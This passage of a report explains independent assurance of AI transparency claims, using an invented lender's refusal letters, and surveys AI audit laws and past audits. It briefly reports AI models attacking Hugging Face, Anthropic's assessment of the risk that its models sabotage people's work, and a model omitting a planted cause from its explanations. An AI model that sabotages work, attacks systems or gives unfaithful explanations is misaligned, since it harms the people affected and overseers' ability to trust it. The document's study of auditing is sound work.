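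Limited assurance could easily mislead readers about C3. The volunteers who saw the letter did slightly better than those who didn't, so nothing came to the assessor's attention to suggest that the letters were useless. She could say the same after almost any study too small to detect a problem. To guard against this, the standard requires enough suitable evidence even for a limited conclusion. She should first ask the lender to pay for a larger study. If the lender prefers to improve the letters first, she has to disclaim a conclusion on C3.

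### What the report must contain

The following entries for the invented lender combine the standard's requirements with those that Brundage and colleagues propose for AI audits.

| Item | Entry in the lender's report |
|---|---|
| System version | The credit model in use from January to March, with its fingerprint, reference score and letter templates |
| Scope and exclusions | Refusal letters from that model; not the overdraft model, refusals entered by hand, or whether the model had a sound basis for scoring unusual applicants |
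| Criteria | C1 to C4 in full, with the date of agreement |
| Level of assurance | Reasonable for C1 and C2; limited planned for C3 but not reached |
| Access | What the assessor could run, read and ask, and anything the lender refused |
| Methods | Sample sizes, random selection, neutral values and the definition of an error |
| Results | One error in 59 letters; four failures in 100 refusals; 64% correct predictions with the letter and 58% without |
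| Interests | A fixed fee from the lender, and any other business or employment links |
| Validity conditions and expiry | Covers these letters only; lapsed as evidence about new letters when the lender retrained the model |

The assessor should also report important findings that fall outside the criteria. If the lender uses the language model that reads bank statements, readers need to know that the model omitted a planted cause from 56 of 80 explanations. The standard allows a separate paragraph for such findings and for her recommendations, provided that the wording doesn't appear to soften or alter the conclusion.

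Brundage and colleagues also want the company's objections recorded, along with the auditor's response. The lender's objections include its complaint that one error in 59 is only 1.7%.

The assessor has no duty to keep testing after she signs the report. But if she later learns something that would have changed it, such as the existence of a hidden model, the standard requires her to respond.

### Preventing a misleading public version

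The lender has good reasons to keep some details private. Applicants' records are confidential, and people could use the exact approval rules to game the model. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, regulators, and a summary to the public.

A summary can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. The lender might publish only the result on C2, under the heading "Independent assessor confirms our reasons". It could mention one error without saying that she read only 59 letters, or leave out the dates so that the result seemed to cover current letters. It could black out the disclaimer on C3 and say the text was commercially sensitive.

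Brundage and colleagues propose having the auditor attest that the summary is fair, requiring a standard format for every summary, and having an arbitrator settle disputes over redactions. The lender's contract should also list what nobody may remove: the criteria, the result on each one, the sample sizes, the period, the exclusions and who paid. If the lender removes anything else, it should mark the gap and give the reason.

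ISAE 3000 requires an assessor to read any other information in the document that contains her report and to tell the company about any inconsistencies. If the lender prints her conclusions in a brochure that still promises "fully transparent" decisions, she should object. The standard doesn't cover advertisements published separately, so the contract needs to cover them.

### The lender's conclusion

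The assessor gives a separate conclusion on each criterion, and then one on the lender's claim. In the invented report, she writes:

- C1: "One of the 59 letters we sampled gave a reason that did not match the log. The letters therefore did not meet C1. We have not established that more than 5% of all letters were wrong."
- C2: "In our opinion, the letters met C2 in all material respects."
- C3: "Our study was too small to show whether the letters help applicants predict what would change a decision. We do not express a conclusion on C3."
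- C4: "We express no conclusion on C4, which depends on tests of later models."
- The claim: "The evidence does not support the lender's statement that its decisions are 'fully transparent', and the statement is not fairly presented."

The conclusion on the claim is adverse. A qualified conclusion would read "fully transparent, except for some of the reasons", which contradicts itself. The reasons are also the main thing a refused applicant learns from her letter, so a failure to show that they match the log is fundamental to the claim. A more modest claim might have received a qualified conclusion on the same evidence.

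The evidence supports a narrower statement: "For refusals by our main credit model between January and March, an independent assessor found, at 95% confidence, that in at least 90% of cases the three inputs named in the letter affected the score more than three random inputs did." The lender should add that "affected" refers to replacing the inputs with neutral values, and that the letters failed the test against the log. It can't say that applicants found the letters useful, or that the letters gave the main reasons, which C2 doesn't test.

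Before a reassessment, the lender has to withdraw the words "fully transparent" and find out how "low income" replaced "card balances". If a template caused the error, it must correct the template, search the logs for everyone affected and write to them. It should also investigate the four refusals that failed C2, since they may show that the attribution method works badly for a group of applicants.

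For C1, the two sides should agree on the larger sample of 181 letters, with up to four errors allowed. For C3, the lender should add a checked counterfactual to its letters and use a pilot study to decide how many volunteers it needs. It must also keep a copy of every model it retires until the assessor has finished with that model's letters.

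## What the law now requires and what past assessments have found

The hypothetical lender hired its assessor voluntarily, and none of the rules below would have required it to. So far, lawmakers have required outside assessment mainly for the largest AI developers, hiring tools in New York City, and the biggest online platforms in the EU. Some of these rules require an outsider to check that a company's disclosure is true, while others require only a check that the company has made one.

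| Rule | Timing | What an outsider must check | Truth or existence of disclosures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits from 1 January 2028 | Large frontier developers' compliance with their safety duties, yearly | Both, for statements about catastrophic risk |
| California SB 813 | Criteria for verifiers due by 1 January 2028 | Nothing | Neither |
| California AB 1405 | Register of auditors from 1 January 2029 | Nothing, but it regulates audits that other laws require | Neither |
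| Virginia HB 797 | Study due by 1 November 2026 | Nothing | Neither |
| White House accord | Auditors hired by 31 December 2026; voluntary | Whether developers' safety controls work | Neither |
| EU AI Act, credit scoring | From 2 December 2027 | Nothing, because providers assess themselves | Truth, but the provider does the checking |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Enforced since July 2023 | Bias in hiring tools, yearly | Only the bias figures |
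| EU Digital Services Act | First audit reports published in late 2024 | The largest platforms' compliance, yearly | Either, depending on the auditor's tests |

### American rules for AI developers

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires the audit of companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, earned over $500 million in the previous year. An equally capable model trained with less computing can fall outside the audit.

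Each company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and a transparency report with every new frontier model. An auditor can check some of the report's contents in minutes, such as whether it lists the languages the model supports. Other duties concern whether the company's statements are true. The company must also follow its framework, so one that promised to test every model before staff use it widely, and then skipped the tests, would be failing that duty. The same section of the Act bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the auditor has to assess compliance with the whole section.

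The ban exempts statements that a company made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. This is more lenient than C1, which counts any wrong reason in a letter as an error, whatever the cause. The Act also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion of damage in one incident. A developer could therefore pass the audit with a model that gives false reasons for everyday decisions.

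The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer is allowed to stop her from copying material or taking notes. She reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and explains her methods. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of her report. The state's Attorney General also receives the redacted copy.

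Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and notes that only the Attorney General can seek them. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue, so the published report may be a stronger deterrent than the fine.

California's SB 813, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to write criteria for designating assessors as "independent verification organizations". Applicants will have to disclose the benchmarks and methods they propose to use, and the agency must set procedures for suspending organisations that misrepresent their findings. The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Developers don't have to hire a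 designated organisation. In a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, an audit carried out to a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case.

AB 1405 adds a public register. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), which reproduces the text, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" audit from 2029 without registering. Auditors must report the limitations of their work, including anything within the scope that they didn't assess and any material gaps in their access. A rule like this would make it harder to hide a result such as the lender's inconclusive study for C3. But the auditor gives the report to the company, and AB 1405 doesn't require the company to publish it. An earlier version also banned auditors from joining a company within 12 months of auditing it. Legislators dropped that ban, and the final version only stops auditors from seeking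 or accepting a job there while the audit is under way.

The register covers audits of controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An assessor checking an advertising claim like "fully transparent" would probably not have to register. MLex (2026) quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, who expects California to build further audit requirements on these laws and calls 2027 "the year of the AI audit". The timing is awkward because Illinois developers must start hiring auditors on the day California's criteria are due, a year before California's register opens.

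Virginia has only commissioned a study. The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426*, which matches HB 797, asks a legislative commission to study whether the state should set up a framework for independent verification organisations and, if so, whether it could license them. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, says it expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

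### The White House accord

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers: controls on models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, says it formalises industry self-regulation.

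An auditor who tests whether a control works does more than confirm that a document exists, but the test covers the control, not what the company tells the public about it. The auditor also reports to the company's own board, and an audit that only the board reads wouldn't count as assurance as accountants define it.

In December the companies agreed to each hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their technical controls by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). They will therefore hire their auditors up to a month before they settle the standards, which they will write themselves. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish. An auditor who took her independence seriously would ask for the chance to see the standards and object to weak ones before starting any tests.

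As Desai pointed out, the accord doesn't say who qualifies as an auditor. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) argues that without rules, firms that audit properly will lose business to those that don't. Both writers sell audits, but developers do have an obvious reason to prefer a cheap, undemanding auditor to a demanding one.

### The EU AI Act's timetable

The EU has postponed its most relevant rules, the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The requirements for systems in listed areas such as credit and employment, including Article 13 on transparency to deployers, now start on 2 December 2027. Those for high-risk AI built into regulated products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028. The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

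The law requires providers to supply correct instructions. But the provider of a credit-scoring system assesses its own compliance under a procedure called internal control, with no outside body involved. A market surveillance authority can later ask for the documentation, and a company that gives authorities incorrect or misleading information risks a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A false statement could still go unnoticed for years if no authority asks to see the documentation.

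### When no assessment takes place

New York City has the longest record of mandatory AI audits. Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates in the city that it uses the tool.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for these disclosures. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%). These low figures don't prove widespread disobedience, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with no published audit may be breaking the law, may use no such tool, or may have decided that its recruiters rely on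 the tool too little for the law to apply. Wright and colleagues call this absence of disclosure "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell these cases apart.

The same discretion may skew the published audits. Nearly all of those in the study reported ratios above 0.8, a rule-of-thumb threshold in American discrimination cases. This may be because most tools are fair by this measure, or because an employer that gets a bad result can stop using the tool, or decide that the law doesn't cover it, and publish nothing.

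Enforcement did little to resolve the uncertainty. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department responsible, which had received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years. The city's helpline misrouted 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made about such tools. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The auditors faced the same difficulty over which tools the law covers, so their cases are only potential, but that difficulty alone doesn't explain such a wide gap.

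A system that relies on complaints was always likely to produce few cases, because a candidate who never receives a notice may not know that a tool rejected her. A register of the tools in use, with a written explanation from each employer that claims an exemption, would at least let an inspector tell whether a missing audit was required.

### When the assessment is too narrow

Even a punctual audit under Local Law 144 answers a small question. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates

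impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most-selected group

If the tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, for example, the ratio for women is 0.75. The auditor calculates this ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, but doesn't have to examine age or disability, or whether the tool picks people who do the job well.

The most important omission for transparency is that the bias auditor doesn't have to check whether the notice to candidates is true. In this notice, employers must list the qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. An employer could publish an accurate, independently tested impact ratio while telling candidates that the tool assesses "communication skills", when it mostly scores them on whether they use certain words.

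The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to the lender's problem. Platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. Auditors examine, among other duties, whether a platform complies with Article 27, which requires it to set out in plain language the main parameters of its recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts, videos or products a person sees. The platform must identify the most significant criteria and give reasons for their relative importance.

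An auditor can treat Article 27 as a documentation check, reading the terms and conditions to confirm that they list the parameters and that a lay person could follow the list. This would not show whether the list is true. To check a video platform's claim that the accounts users follow matter most, for example, the auditor would have to run the recommender with the information about followed accounts neutralised, as in the test for C2.

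The Commission's rules for these audits require reasonable assurance and allow auditors to experiment on algorithmic systems, so an auditor can test whether a recommender's behaviour matches its stated parameters. But Article 27 gives no figure for how closely the two must match, so two auditors could reach a positive opinion after very different amounts of work. Readers of a favourable opinion on Article 27 should therefore check the description of the tests to see whether the auditor ran the recommender or only reviewed documents about it.

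### When findings change nothing

Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. An employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.5 can publish the figure and keep using the tool, although it may face a claim under ordinary discrimination law. The city relied on candidates and the public to react, but Wright and colleagues found that the disclosures were hard to find and of limited use to job seekers.

The Digital Services Act has a better mechanism for acting on audit findings. If the audit opinion is anything other than positive, the auditor makes recommendations, and the platform has a month to report how it will carry them out. A platform that rejects a recommendation must explain why and say what else it has done to address the problem. It can still refuse, and the outcome then depends on the regulator.

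Regulators don't necessarily wait for audits before enforcing disclosure rules. In July 2024, months before platforms published their first audit reports, the Commission published preliminary findings from its own investigation of X, formerly Twitter, including shortcomings in the company's public database of advertisements. It fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly because of those shortcomings.

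Illinois falls between these two. The auditor must explain any material deviation and recommend improvements, and the developer must publish the redacted report, but the Act doesn't set a deadline for acting on the recommendations. A developer that repeats the same deviation the next year will have a second public report against it, which should make the Attorney General's case easier.

### Outside reviews of developers' own reports

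Some AI developers have asked for outside review though no law required it. In 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report on the risk that its models would sabotage people's work in ways that could contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible. METR reviewed the report and agreed with that conclusion, but disagreed about how strong some of the evidence and arguments were.

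METR agreed with the conclusion, but its disagreement with part of the argument still matters, because the developer may rely on that weak part when it assesses its next model. Later reviewers can use the published disagreement to decide what to check. It is less useful for checking whether developers in general tell the truth, because Anthropic chose to write the report and have METR review it, and a developer with something to hide could choose to do neither.

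Outside investigators can depend heavily on a developer, even when they are examining a serious incident. METR investigated in 2026 after OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. According to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), the work used about $400,000 in free model credits from OpenAI. That amount is within the range Brundage and colleagues estimated for an entire AAL-1 audit. METR also used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack.

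Neither fact shows that the findings were wrong. But few evaluators could have paid such a bill themselves, so a less cooperative developer could have limited the investigation by refusing the credits. An independent fund for computing costs would prevent that. Related models may also make the same errors, as could happen when the lender and its assessor check letters with models from the same family.

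### Assessments that led to corrections

The clearest correction followed *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), an audit that no company had requested. It tested commercial programs that classify faces as male or female, and found that those from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test after all three companies had released new versions, and found that error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points.

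Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, which *Gender Shades* had not named. The two companies' error rates for the same group were 31.4% and 22.5%. Public naming probably helped, but without earlier figures for Amazon and Kairos, we can't tell how much they had improved over the same period. The auditors had only black-box access, which was enough because anyone can see whether a program has misclassified a photograph, whereas a false explanation looks the same from outside as a true one.

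The Apple Card case is closer to the example of the invented lender. In 2019 customers complained that the card, which Goldman Sachs issued, offered women lower credit limits than their husbands. New York's Department of Financial Services examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants in the state. In its 2021 report it found no unlawful discrimination, but it did find shortcomings in customer service and transparency, which the bank and Apple had taken steps to remedy. The regulator could compel the bank to hand over data, and it looked beyond the original allegation. An assessor contracted to check only for discrimination might have cleared the bank without finding the transparency problems.

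Reviews can also change a developer's work before publication. In 2025 OpenAI asked METR and other outsiders to comment on how it estimated the harm criminals could do by retraining its gpt-oss models, whose parameters anyone can download. OpenAI adopted some of their recommendations and rejected others. Getting the comments before publication probably helped, since changing an experiment is much easier for a company than withdrawing a claim it has already made.

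### Whether compulsory audits improve conduct

Business groups have opposed compulsory audits. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, urged Virginia's legislators to reject a version of HB 797 that it understood to make verification mandatory, because it saw no clear evidence that this would better protect consumers or the public. In California, according to Citizen Portal, the state's Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 premature because the field lacks objective standards, and warned that a register without them would "breed distrust".

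People who want stricter rules also worry about poor audits. Goodman and Trehu (2022), in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, argue that poorly specified audits can give false comfort and hide the problems they should reveal. The Center for Democracy and Technology favours outside assessment, but its *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes how hard it still is to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend. A compulsory audit using a poor measure could be worse than none, because the lender in the invented example could then claim to have met a legal standard.

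Supporters reply that auditors have strong reasons to protect their reputations. The Transparency Coalition cites Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, which collapsed after the fraud came to light. This argument is weak on its own, because Andersen had the same reasons before the fraud and signed the accounts anyway.

Better evidence comes from pollution audits. In Gujarat, India, many factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants there, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They found that under the usual system, in which plants chose and paid their auditors, the auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. These compulsory audits made polluting factories look compliant,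 and critics of AI audits fear a similar result.

For about half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had someone else repeat a random selection of their measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the limit, and their plants reduced their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things together, it can't show which mattered most, but it does show that either side of the dispute can be right about the same legal requirement, depending on who picks the auditor and whether anyone checks the auditor's work.

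By that standard, the new American rules are incomplete. The Illinois Act bans fees that depend on the result, but developers will still choose and pay their auditors, and no one is required to repeat part of the audit. California's agency will be able to investigate complaints about registered auditors and remove auditors from the register, but someone must first notice that an audit was wrong.

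Some claims are also harder to re-audit than others. A second assessor could rerun the lender's 100 refusals on the preserved model in a day and compare her results with the first assessor's. A judgement that a frontier model poses little risk of catastrophe is much harder to check, because much of the evidence concerns events that haven't happened. Legislators have made audits compulsory first for the claims that are hardest to re-audit.
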